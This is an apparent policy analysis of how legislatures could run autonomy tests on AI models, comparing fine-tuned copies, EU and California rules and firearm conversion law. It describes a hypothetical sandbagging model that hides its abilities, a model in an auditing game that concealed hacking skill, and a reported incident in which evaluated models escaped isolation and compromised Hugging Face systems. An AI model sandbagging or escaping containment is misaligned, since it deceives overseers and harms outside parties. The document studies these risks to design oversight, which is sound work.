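A fine-tuned copy differs from the original model, but its score can still be good evidence about the original. The strength of that evidence depends on what the law restricts. If the law covers models that someone could easily make autonomous, a copy that becomes autonomous after modest training shows directly that the law covers the original. If the law covers only what the delivered model can do, the evaluator also has to show that the ability did not come from the training.

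European and American lawmakers have written rules for modified AI models, mostly to settle who is responsible for them. American gun law is a closer parallel to an autonomy test because it judges some weapons by what an owner could readily turn them into.

### The developer's objection

In the invented case, fine-tuning raised model A's score from 20 to 58, past the pass mark of 50. Its developer could argue as follows:

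1. The statute restricts the model that the developer made.
2. Fine-tuning produces a model with different weights, which behaves differently.
3. A model with different weights and behaviour is a different model.
4. The score of 58 therefore belongs to a model that the developer did not make, and it cannot decide whether the statute restricts model A.

The second premise is clearly true. The third is doubtful, and developers might regret winning a case with it. If every change to the weights made a new model, an approval would lapse with the first small update, and a developer whose model failed the test could escape the result by training the model for another hour.

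The evaluator doesn't need to refute the third premise, though, because people often learn about one thing by altering a sample of it. A chemist can test tap water for lead by adding a reagent that changes colour if lead is present. The sample is no longer the water that came out of the tap, but its colour still shows whether the tap water contained lead. Similarly, the evaluator can use the trained copy to measure the original.

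The chemist also has to test the reagent in pure water to check that it doesn't change colour by itself. A control model provides a similar check in an autonomy test, but a less reliable one, because it may learn more slowly than the model under test.

Under a statute limited to present abilities, the reply fails if the training taught the model the skill being tested. Under the wider "easily" wording, some teaching is acceptable, but the reply fails if the training took far more money or expertise than the people lawmakers are worried about could obtain. For example, a copy that a leading laboratory has trained for a year mostly shows what that laboratory can do.

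Testing a fine-tuned copy fails if the law concerns a model's habits. Suppose a statute applies only to models that delete files without seeking permission. Agent training may remove the habit of seeking permission, so the copy can't show whether the original had it. Even without training, connecting a model to tools may change its behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says that inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers rests on a strong and unsubstantiated assumption, although the paper's own evidence against that assumption is preliminary. An evaluator should therefore measure habits on the delivered version, in the kind of software that customers will use, and keep the trained copy for measuring ability.

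### Versions and new models in European rules

The EU Code's glossary supports the evaluator, because it would count the trained copy of model A as another version of model A. Samwald and colleagues treat versions "fine-tuned for different purposes" as versions of the same model, along with versions that have different tools or safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and their counterparts with few or no safeguards. The developer's report to the AI Office must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when "fully elicited".

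The glossary makes an exception for comparisons between models, where "model" means a single version. One such comparison is used to decide whether a developer can skip outside evaluation because its model is as safe as an earlier one. An autonomy test compares a model with a fixed standard, not another model, so the broader meaning seems to fit better. A legislature that borrows the definition should still say which meaning it intends.

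The developer can quote a recital of the AI Act (one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose), which says that general-purpose models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models". But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with its large initial training run. The Commission treats whatever the developer does to the model afterwards, or has someone do on its behalf, as part of the same model, even after release. So if model A's developer had itself trained the copy on the 300 recorded runs, it could not easily have called the result a new model.

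The European Commission applies different rules when somebody else modifies the model. That person takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional cases.

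If model A took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. One pass through the 300 runs takes 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations by the earlier estimate, so the evaluator would need some 460,000 passes to reach the threshold. The copy is therefore far from being a new model when judged by computing power. But if it completes 58 tasks instead of 20, its capabilities have arguably changed significantly, which is the kind of change the threshold is meant to identify. Both sides could cite the guidelines but not rely on them completely, because they are not binding and the Commission calls the threshold only indicative.

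It would also be odd if the score counted when the developer did the training but not when a regulator used the same data and settings. The guidelines leave some room to avoid this, because who counts as having modified a model depends on the circumstances. An important factor may be who controls the weights, for example when someone fine-tunes a model through an API. An evaluator who trained model A on the developer's servers might therefore not count as a separate modifier.

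A developer can't rely on existing or planned safeguards to get its model removed from the systemic-risk class, because the Commission regards safeguards as ways of managing the risk. A legislature could apply the same reasoning to autonomy. Training model A to stop and ask for permission might make it safer to use, but would not show that the model was unable to continue without it.

### Derivatives in California's SB 1047

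SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with modified models more explicitly. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy from an archive of AI laws, separates "covered models" from "covered model derivatives". A model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Fine-tuning it created a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. Whoever did that much training became a developer, with a developer's duties. (An analysis by the California Assembly summarises a version of the bill with the same computing limit for fine-tuning but no cost limit.)

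Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies whose fine-tuning stayed within the computing limit but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the last category oddly excluded copies with cheaper fine-tuning. The copy of model A would be excluded for this reason, although it might still have qualified as a derivative once the evaluator connected it to agent software.

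Under the bill's testing duties, a developer had to write a safety protocol before training a covered model, describing in detail how its tests would assess the risks of "post-training modifications". The definition of those modifications includes fine-tuning, access to tools and the removal of safeguards, and it sets no minimum cost. A developer therefore could not have left cheap fine-tuning out of its plans on the ground that it produced somebody else's model. However, the bill did not require the developer to fine-tune anything, and a developer might have tried to assess the risk another way.

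SB 1047 also prohibited developers from using a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but exempted use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". A developer could therefore have made a dangerous copy to find out how dangerous the original could become. An autonomy statute would need a similar exemption, or the evaluator might break the law by running the test.

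### Responsibility for a copy and evidence about the original

The Commission's threshold and most of SB 1047's limits determine who is responsible for a modified model, but they don't address what an evaluator may do to a test copy that nobody will use. Under the AI Act, a provider is someone who puts a model on the market, so an evaluator who trained, scored and deleted a copy would not become a provider even if the training exceeded the one-third threshold.

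In ordinary use, too, a modified model can be evidence about the original even when the original provider isn't responsible for what it does. Suppose a customer spends a few thousand dollars turning model A into an agent that commits fraud. The customer may be solely to blame for the fraud, but the case is still good evidence that someone can easily make model A autonomous. Now suppose a rival company retrains model A with half as much computing power as the original training took. The rival takes on a provider's duties. The new model's high score is also poor evidence about A, but for a different reason, which is that so much training is hardly an easy modification.

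The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. A regulator could infer that developers can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should therefore test for them. The guidelines don't draw that conclusion, and a developer could reply that a threshold meant to spare small businesses from paperwork is a poor measure of what developers can predict.

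### Weapons that an owner can readily convert

US federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that shoots, is designed to shoot, or "can be readily restored to shoot" more than one shot automatically with a single function of the trigger. The ATF, the agency that enforces federal gun laws, explained these three alternatives in a ruling on the KG-9 pistol. All three have close counterparts in AI models.

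| Part of the definition | Weapon | Comparable model |
|---|---|---|
| "Shoots" | Fires automatically now | Passes the autonomy mark as delivered |
| "Readily restored" | Once fired automatically, but no longer does | Could work as an agent until its developer trained it not to |
| "Designed to shoot" | Has never fired automatically, but its design makes this possible after a simple change to its parts or the removal of one | Has never worked as an agent, but would do so if it stopped asking for confirmation |

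The ATF put the KG-9 in the last group and classified it as a machine gun, although the pistol had never worked as one. Under a law written this way, a developer who argued that its model had never acted autonomously would lose if a simple enough change could make it do so.

Model A is harder to classify. If the 300 runs only corrected its habits, it resembles the KG-9. If it did not know how to repair servers until the runs taught it, none of the three descriptions fits well. A better comparison in that case is the federal definition of an ordinary firearm, which includes weapons that cannot yet fire but can readily be converted to do so.

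Before issuing its final rule, *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2022), the ATF proposed a definition of "readily" that describes how quick and easy a conversion must be. The proposed wording, reproduced in the firearms magazine Small Arms Review, covers a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", even if a faster one exists. The factors, none of them decisive alone, include the time, difficulty and cost of the process, the skill and tools it needs, whether the person needs extra parts and can easily get them, and how much has to change.

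For model A, the parts that matter most are the 300 training runs. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one pass through them would take five hours of chip time, although a model with 100 billion parameters would need several chips to hold it. Producing the runs could take much longer. If each one records eight hours of skilled work, like the tasks in the test, they represent 2,400 hours, or more than a year of one person's labour. Paying for that work would be a serious obstacle for a thief who couldn't download similar runs for free. Fine-tuning on the same 300 runs could therefore count as a modest modification in one year and a substantial one in another, depending on what other people had published.

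According to the ATF, courts have repeatedly rejected the argument that the word "readily" makes the machine-gun definition too vague. The word still leads to disputes. In *United States v. One TRW, Model M14 et al*, William Alverson, whose rifle had been seized, argued on appeal that the government had not shown that the rifle was designed to fire automatically or that anyone could readily restore it to do so. Judge Moore, writing for the majority, upheld the forfeiture, but another judge dissented. A legislature that chose similar wording for AI would probably survive a vagueness challenge, but it should expect disagreement over individual models, with much more money at stake than in a case about a rifle.

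The comparison with firearms supports using a fine-tuned copy as evidence. A gunsmith can show that a rifle is readily restorable to automatic fire by restoring it, and arguing that the restored rifle is a different one would be a weak defence.

The comparison with converting a rifle into a machine gun fails because a fine-tuned model can be copied. Somebody has to convert each rifle, so the time and skill involved limit how many people end up with a machine gun. With an AI model, one skilled person can do the fine-tuning and publish the result, sometimes as a small adapter that anyone with the original weights can attach in minutes. A legal test based only on the effort an average user would need to do the fine-tuning would ignore this sharing, while a test based only on the effort needed after publication would treat nearly every open-weight model as easy to convert.

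An examiner can also take a rifle apart and see which component is missing. Nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's weights how much training it needs, so the evaluator has to train it to find out. Whether a gun fires automatically is usually clear, whereas a model's autonomy is a score on a chosen set of tasks. The gun rules offer useful factors for deciding whether a modification is easy, but they don't help decide whether a copy that scores 49 differs from one that scores 51.

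### A predictor turned into an agent

The new-system objection is strongest for a model that its developer built not to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design, called Scientist AI. One component generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions by estimating probabilities. If asked whether a command would repair a server, Scientist AI would give a probability without running the command. Its designers intend it for research and as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose.

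Bengio and colleagues also explain how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. It is supposed to treat each question separately and remember nothing between them, but someone could feed its own outputs and new observations back into the next query. They want to avoid this when using it as a non-agentic system. They also warn that asking it for plans of action could bring back some of the risks of agents, even though nobody had trained it for reward.

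Neither route changes the weights. Suppose a program lists ten possible commands for repairing a server and gets the predictor's estimate of how likely each is to work. The program runs the most promising command, adds the result to the next set of queries, and repeats this until the server is up. The predictor only estimates probabilities, but together with the program it completes a task with many steps. A ban on fine-tuning before the test might not protect a developer of predictors, because an evaluator could reach the pass mark by adding ordinary software to the predictor.

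The evaluator would have to check where the ten commands came from. If another AI model suggested them, part of the result is due to that model. Suppose the other model completes 15 of the 100 tasks by itself and 55 when the predictor ranks its suggestions. The predictor adds 40 tasks, but the score of 55 measures the two models together. If the other model is freely available, the combination may still count as an easy modification.

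A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sets out a formal safety argument for the predictor, but states that its guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agentic system. The paper does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that other people build around the predictor. In the paper's design, any agency the system needs comes from scaffolding that people can inspect, and the predictor helps to block actions that are too likely to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch, while the predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the weakness, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. This protects people who keep the scaffold in place, but someone who stole the weights could write a different one.

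Fine-tuning would undermine the safety argument more directly. The predictor's training must never reward it for what happens in the world as a result of its answers. Under this and other assumptions, Bengio and colleagues derive a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten million. The reason given for expecting a small C is that nothing in the training rewards a predictor for bringing about particular events. That reason would not apply to the trained copy, because reinforcement learning on agent tasks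 rewards the model for bringing about events, such as getting a server to work.

Training the predictor to imitate recorded runs also conflicts with its design. It is supposed to treat what people write as evidence to be explained, so that it doesn't adopt their goals. Training it to produce an engineer's next command pushes it to copy the engineer.

The developer can therefore point out that, besides having different weights, the copy has lost the properties that made the original a Scientist AI, and that no safety argument for the original covers it. Under a statute about present abilities, this is a strong defence. A predictor that, as delivered, can't issue a command is a tool, and testing it after agent training would mostly measure something its developer deliberately did not build. To rebut this, the evaluator would need good evidence that the original already had the relevant knowledge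 and could already plan and persist through a long task.

Under Aguirre's definitions, the same facts count against the developer. If 300 recorded runs turn the predictor into a capable agent, it fails his condition about modest modification, even if its developer sincerely wanted a tool. Losing the safety guarantee adds to the problem, because the people most likely to convert the predictor are those who care least about the guarantee.

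This may seem harsh on a developer who chose the safer design. A fairer test would compare the modified predictor with the agents people could build without it. Restricting the predictor would protect almost nobody if the same training runs and money could turn a free open-weight model into an equally good agent. But if the predictor became a much better agent than any free model, a thief would gain a great deal by stealing it.

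It is unclear how much training the conversion would take. The 2026 paper sets requirements for preparing the predictor's training data but gives no finished algorithm for doing so. The amount may also depend on how a developer builds the system. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term and training the system from scratch in the long term, because a model that has learned by imitating people could have picked up human-like agency. A guardrail adapted from a language model that already worked as an agent would resemble the rifle that once fired automatically, and training on a few recorded runs might be enough to make it an agent again. A predictor trained from scratch might need far more training, so a statute could reasonably restrict the adapted model and exempt the predictor even if they gave users the same answers.

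## What rules could a legislature write, and how would they decide hard cases?

A law that bans fine-tuning before an autonomy test would leave all five hypothetical models below unrestricted, while one that requires the evaluator to spare no effort in fine-tuning would restrict them all. Three intermediate rules would restrict some of the models and not others, but each gives a doubtful result for at least one model. Whichever rule it chooses, the legislature also has to decide who does the fine-tuning, who has to prove what, when to repeat the test, and what happens to the fine-tuned copy.

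### Five draft rules

Each rule uses the same pass mark as before, 50% of the tasks. The wording is illustrative and does not come from any bill.

| Rule | Draft statutory sentence |
|---|---|
| No tuning | The evaluator shall score the model with the weights its developer supplies and shall not change them. |
| General tuning | The evaluator may train the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal, but not on tasks of the kind the test scores. |
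| Budgeted tuning | The evaluator may train the model on tasks of the kind the test scores, within the tuning budget, and shall decide the result only on task families absent from that training. |
| Best effort | The evaluator shall use every available training method to reach the highest score it can, except training on the test tasks or their solutions. |
| Two scores | A score at or above the pass mark as delivered restricts the model, while such a score only after training within the tuning budget obliges the regulator to inquire whether to restrict it. |

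The tuning budget would have to limit data, computing power and staff time together. Under the two-score rule, the second score comes from new tasks in the families the model practised. These scores tend to be too high, but the regulator can accept that because a false alarm leads only to an inquiry.

### The same five models under each rule

Besides model A, the cases are:

- a sandbagging model that could complete about 70% of the tasks but hides it
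- a weak model that a leading laboratory could teach to do the work in a year, at great expense
- a strong base model, which its developer trained only to predict text and never to follow instructions
- a predictor like Scientist AI that modest fine-tuning turns into an agent.

Model A's scores as delivered and after budgeted tuning come from the earlier example. The other scores are assumptions, in percent.

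| Model | As delivered | General tuning | Budgeted tuning, practised families | Budgeted tuning, other families | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 32 | 72 | 44 | 80 |
| Sandbagging model | 15 | 17 | 70 | 18 or 68 | 75 |
| Weak model | 5 | 7 | 14 | 8 | 55 |
| Base model | 2 | 54 | 76 | 62 | 86 |
| Predictor | 0 | 38 | 68 | 56 | 80 |

The sandbagging model has two possible scores on other families because it might hide its ability in each family separately. If so, training on some families would not bring out that ability in the rest.

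| Model | No tuning | General tuning | Budgeted tuning | Best effort | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Restricted | Inquiry |
| Sandbagging model | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Either | Restricted | Inquiry |
| Weak model | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Restricted | Unrestricted |
| Base model | Unrestricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Inquiry |
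| Predictor | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Restricted | Restricted | Inquiry |

### Where the verdicts are open to dispute

Budgeted tuning leaves model A unrestricted because the model completes only 44% of the unfamiliar tasks. That result is reasonable if the statute covers present abilities, though 50 tasks are too few to make it secure. If the statute instead covers models that someone can easily make autonomous, the rule may let a dangerous model through, because model A scores 72% on the task families it practised.

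Under the two-score rule, model A goes to an inquiry. The regulator could ask what the 300 recorded runs would cost an outsider, whether a single example produces much of the gain, and whether a free model would do as well after the same training. The main risk is delay, because the developer may keep selling the model during the inquiry. A legislature could set a deadline, such as 90 days, and decide in advance what happens if the regulator misses it.

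An existing EU power could cover part of this gap. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets procedures for enforcing the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, lets the Commission urgently keep a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, but it must act before it opens formal proceedings. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), a Future of Life Institute submission, recommended dropping that time restriction and stating explicitly that the power covers models already on sale, but the final text does neither.

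The no-tuning and general-tuning rules both miss the sandbagging model, an error that fine-tuning should prevent. Budgeted tuning may miss it too. A rule that counts only unfamiliar families would have missed Oak, the model in the auditing game that hid its hacking ability. A large gap between scores on practised and unfamiliar families is a warning sign of sandbagging, but model A has a gap of 28 points and no known sandbagging. The legislature could add an exception for large gaps that lets the evaluator train a fresh copy on one example from each unfamiliar family.

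Only the best-effort rule restricts the weak model, and its verdict depends more on the evaluator's resources than on the model. Restricting this model would achieve little even against a hostile government that might spend as much as the evaluator, because that government could start from a free model of similar strength. The rule also has no natural stopping point for training. A developer whose model scored 45% could never be sure it had passed, because another month of training might raise the score to 50%.

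A ban on all tuning works poorly for the base model. Someone who acquires a model that can't follow instructions will usually train it further, so the score of 2% measures its performance in a form that hardly anyone intends to use. Under the two-score rule, the model goes to an inquiry even though general tuning alone raises its score above the threshold. A legislature could avoid that delay by requiring general tuning before the first score whenever a developer supplies a base model.

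A developer could also exploit the words "as delivered" by releasing a base model and then, a week later, a small adapter that turns it into an agent. Neither file would reach the pass mark by itself. The statute should therefore define the delivered model as including every adapter, tool and program that the developer or its affiliates supply for it.

If general tuning raises the predictor's score to 38%, as assumed here, the rule doesn't restrict it, but at 50% it would. After budgeted tuning, the predictor scores 56% and is restricted, which is right under the "easily" wording but a false alarm under a statute about present abilities. Ordinary software can also turn the predictor into an agent, so a no-tuning rule has to specify which software the evaluator may add.

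### Who should do the training?

The developer has the engineers, the software and the weights, but it benefits from a low score. A regulator doesn't have that motive, but few public bodies could train a leading model by themselves. As a compromise, the evaluator could choose the data and settings while the developer's staff run the training on the developer's machines. The evaluator would then need to check that the staff ran the job it ordered, for example by repeating part of it.

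European law now gives outsiders much of the access they would need. *Article 92* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate a model when it has too little information to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets the Commission demand, among other things, the model's weights, the ability to inspect and modify the "system state" during use, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must also make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

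The regulation does not mention fine-tuning. Access to the weights on the same terms as employees should allow it, because developers' employees routinely fine-tune models. But a developer could argue that the power to modify the system state covers only temporary changes during a session. An autonomy statute could avoid this dispute by naming fine-tuning in its list.

An evaluator's independence matters even more when the evaluator trains the model, because careless training can lower the score and is hard to distinguish from a sincere attempt that failed. The European Commission must consider an expert's ties to developers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and each expert must declare their interests. Uuk wanted stricter rules after August 2028 that would automatically exclude experts who had a conflict of interest involving any developer in the previous year. He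 also proposed banning experts from joining a developer for 12 months after their appointment. Until August 2028, he would let people move straight from developers into evaluation, because so few others are qualified. The regulation contains neither the automatic exclusion nor the ban on joining a developer.

### Who bears the burden of proof near the pass mark?

Who bears the burden of proof can affect the verdict as much as the choice of tuning rule. Suppose a statute requires 95% confidence and the test has 100 independent tasks. A regulator who has to prove that a model can complete at least half of all such tasks needs a score of about 60. A developer who has to prove that it can't needs a score of about 40 or lower. Model A scored 58 overall after fine-tuning, so whichever side bears the burden loses.

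Either choice produces many errors near the pass mark. If the regulator bears the burden, a model that really completes 55% of such tasks will score below 60%, and avoid restriction, about four times in five. If the developer bears it, a model that really completes 45% will score above 40%, and face restriction, just as often. Adding tasks reduces both errors. If model A kept succeeding on 58% of tasks, about 150 tasks would distinguish it from a model that succeeds on 50%. The statute could require the evaluator to add tasks, up to a fixed limit, whenever the interval includes the pass mark.

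The EU Code makes developers bear much of this uncertainty. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), requires signatories to show that a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed. They must include a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation in their own tests, among other things. That approach suits duties such as reporting and better security, where a false alarm does little harm. It would be much harder to justify for prison sentences like those in the Sanders–Casar proposal.

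A legislature could require stronger evidence for heavier penalties. On a 100-task test, a score of 41 or more might bring security and reporting duties unless the developer disproved the result with a larger test, while only a score of 60 or more could lead to a ban. Criminal liability could apply only to a developer who ignored a final decision, so that nobody would go to prison over a disputed measurement.

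The burden of proof could also depend on who has the evidence. The regulator would have to show that the evaluator stayed within the tuning budget and kept test tasks out of the training data. The developer would have to support claims that only it can check, such as a claim that the model saw solutions to the test tasks during its original training.

### What does a developer need to contest the result?

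To repeat the test, a developer needs to know exactly what the evaluator did. The record should contain:

- a digital fingerprint of the starting weights, which changes if anyone alters the file
- the training data, settings and computing power
- every version of the model that the evaluator tried, with its score
- the prompts, tools and number of attempts
- the complete run for each test task, including any run that the evaluator repeated or excluded.

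The list of versions matters because an evaluator who tried 20 versions and reported one may have chosen a lucky score. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires developers to report how they elicited the model's capabilities and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Five would not be enough for an appeal, because if the scorer had made mistakes on ten runs out of 100, a random sample of five would miss all of them 58% of the time.

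The developer also needs the original model to remain available. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to the same version even after the developer replaces it, so that others can replicate an evaluation. A fingerprint and a duty to preserve the tested weights would serve the same purpose in a legal appeal.

Even when a test is repeated honestly, the score will rarely be exactly the same. If the first score was 58% and a repetition on 100 new tasks gave 47%, chance could explain the difference, because two such scores can easily differ by up to about 14 points. The appeal body should combine the results rather than accept the more recent one. The combined score, 52.5%, is still too close to the mark for a confident decision.

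Secret test tasks make an appeal harder, because showing them to the developer would make them unreliable for testing its next model. Under the EU procedure, after the European Commission sends its preliminary findings, the developer can name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the unredacted file, but they may not share its contents with the developer. If one of them joins the developer or a competitor during the case or in the three years after it, the Commission must be told. A similar arrangement could let outside experts inspect the test tasks and scoring.

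The developer gets at least 21 days to reply to the findings and can ask for more time. The reply can be up to 50 pages plus annexes. Twenty-one days is probably enough to rerun a short fine-tuning job from complete records, but not to record hundreds of new examples. A developer who argues that the evaluator used poor data should be able to get an extension to collect better data.

The outcome also matters to customers and researchers. Uuk proposed publishing a redacted summary of each evaluation's findings and letting independent researchers submit evidence during enforcement proceedings. The final regulation requires neither. Outsiders could judge the verdict of an autonomy test without seeing the tasks if the scores before and after fine-tuning, the budget and the control model's result were published.

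### When should a model be tested again?

A model can become easier to convert while its weights stay the same, for example when someone publishes recorded runs like those used on model A. A statute that requires a new test only when the developer changes the model would not cover such cases.

*Code of Practice for GPAI* requires a developer to update its report when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as substantially better evaluation methods, which could include a new way of fine-tuning. The developer must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would make its case fail. Its most capable models need a new report every six months, unless their capabilities have not changed. It is unclear how this exception applies to fine-tuning, since a developer could say that the delivered model is as capable as before.

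A regulator could detect better training methods by regularly fine-tuning a few reference models with the latest public methods and data. Suppose the control model B, which scored 24 after the original training, scores 40 after a new method. A rise that large on 100 tasks would be unlikely to happen by chance. The regulator would then retest every model that had scored within 16 points of the pass mark (from 34 to 49). Model B might benefit less from the new method than a stronger model would, so the reference group should include at least one model close to the pass mark.

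Independent researchers could give earlier warning. After a release, the Code requires developers to give suitable outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. But the Code doesn't promise these researchers permission to fine-tune, and without it they would miss the change that matters most here.

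A failed retest should restrict the model from that date, without punishing the developer for earlier sales that were legal. The EU rules already let the European Commission reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly. If the developer has published the model's weights, regulators can respond to a failed retest only by warning people and stopping the developer's own distribution, so the initial test needs a larger safety margin.

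### Custody of the trained copy

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the company's models escaped their isolation from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

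Fine-tuning a model for an autonomy test may produce an agent more capable than anything its developer has released. Containment should start when training starts, especially if the evaluator uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many actions that nobody has checked. The test can run on isolated machines, with saved copies of websites in place of the live internet. This makes some tasks less realistic, so the evaluator may need to leave them out.

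The statute should also name someone with the authority and duty to stop the test at the first unexplained outside connection. That person should not be responsible for meeting the test deadline, since a pause could make the evaluator miss it.

The European Commission has a new power to require a developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluation. This helps keep the test secret, but it could also disable tools that would detect the trained copy reaching an outside system. An evaluator that uses this power should set up its own monitoring before the developer switches off the logging.

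Existing security rules would protect some trained copies. *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires developers to keep a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, encrypt those weights, limit who can use them and put models in isolated computing environments. Models less capable than at least one model with published weights are exempt from the security commitment. The Code makes this comparison separately for each version of a model, so a trained copy could need protection even if the original did not. These duties apply to developers. The EU's implementing regulation requires outside experts to maintain security protocols, but it has no specific rules for trained copies. An autonomy statute would therefore have to apply equivalent protections to regulators and their experts.

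Neither side should use the copy for anything except the test and an appeal. Under the Code, developers are already not supposed to train their models on outside evaluators' test runs without permission, and a statute could extend this to the evaluator's training data and the copy itself. Otherwise a developer could use a publicly funded test to improve its next product. A developer that wanted to sell the copy would have to submit it as a new version, and 58 would be the starting evidence of that version's score as delivered.

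The evaluator has to keep the fine-tuned copy until the time for an appeal has passed, because the developer may want to examine it. But if the evaluator trained a small adapter, it can delete the combined model immediately and keep only the encrypted adapter. Someone who stole the adapter would still need the original weights, although for an open-weight model those are freely available.

Even after the copy is deleted, a thief with the original weights could recreate it from the same training data and settings that let a developer repeat the training. The regulator should therefore protect those records as carefully as the copy, and keep them for as long as a court might need them. The fingerprints, scores and a general account of the method can stay on file after that, because they show what the evaluator decided but don't enable anyone to rebuild the agent.
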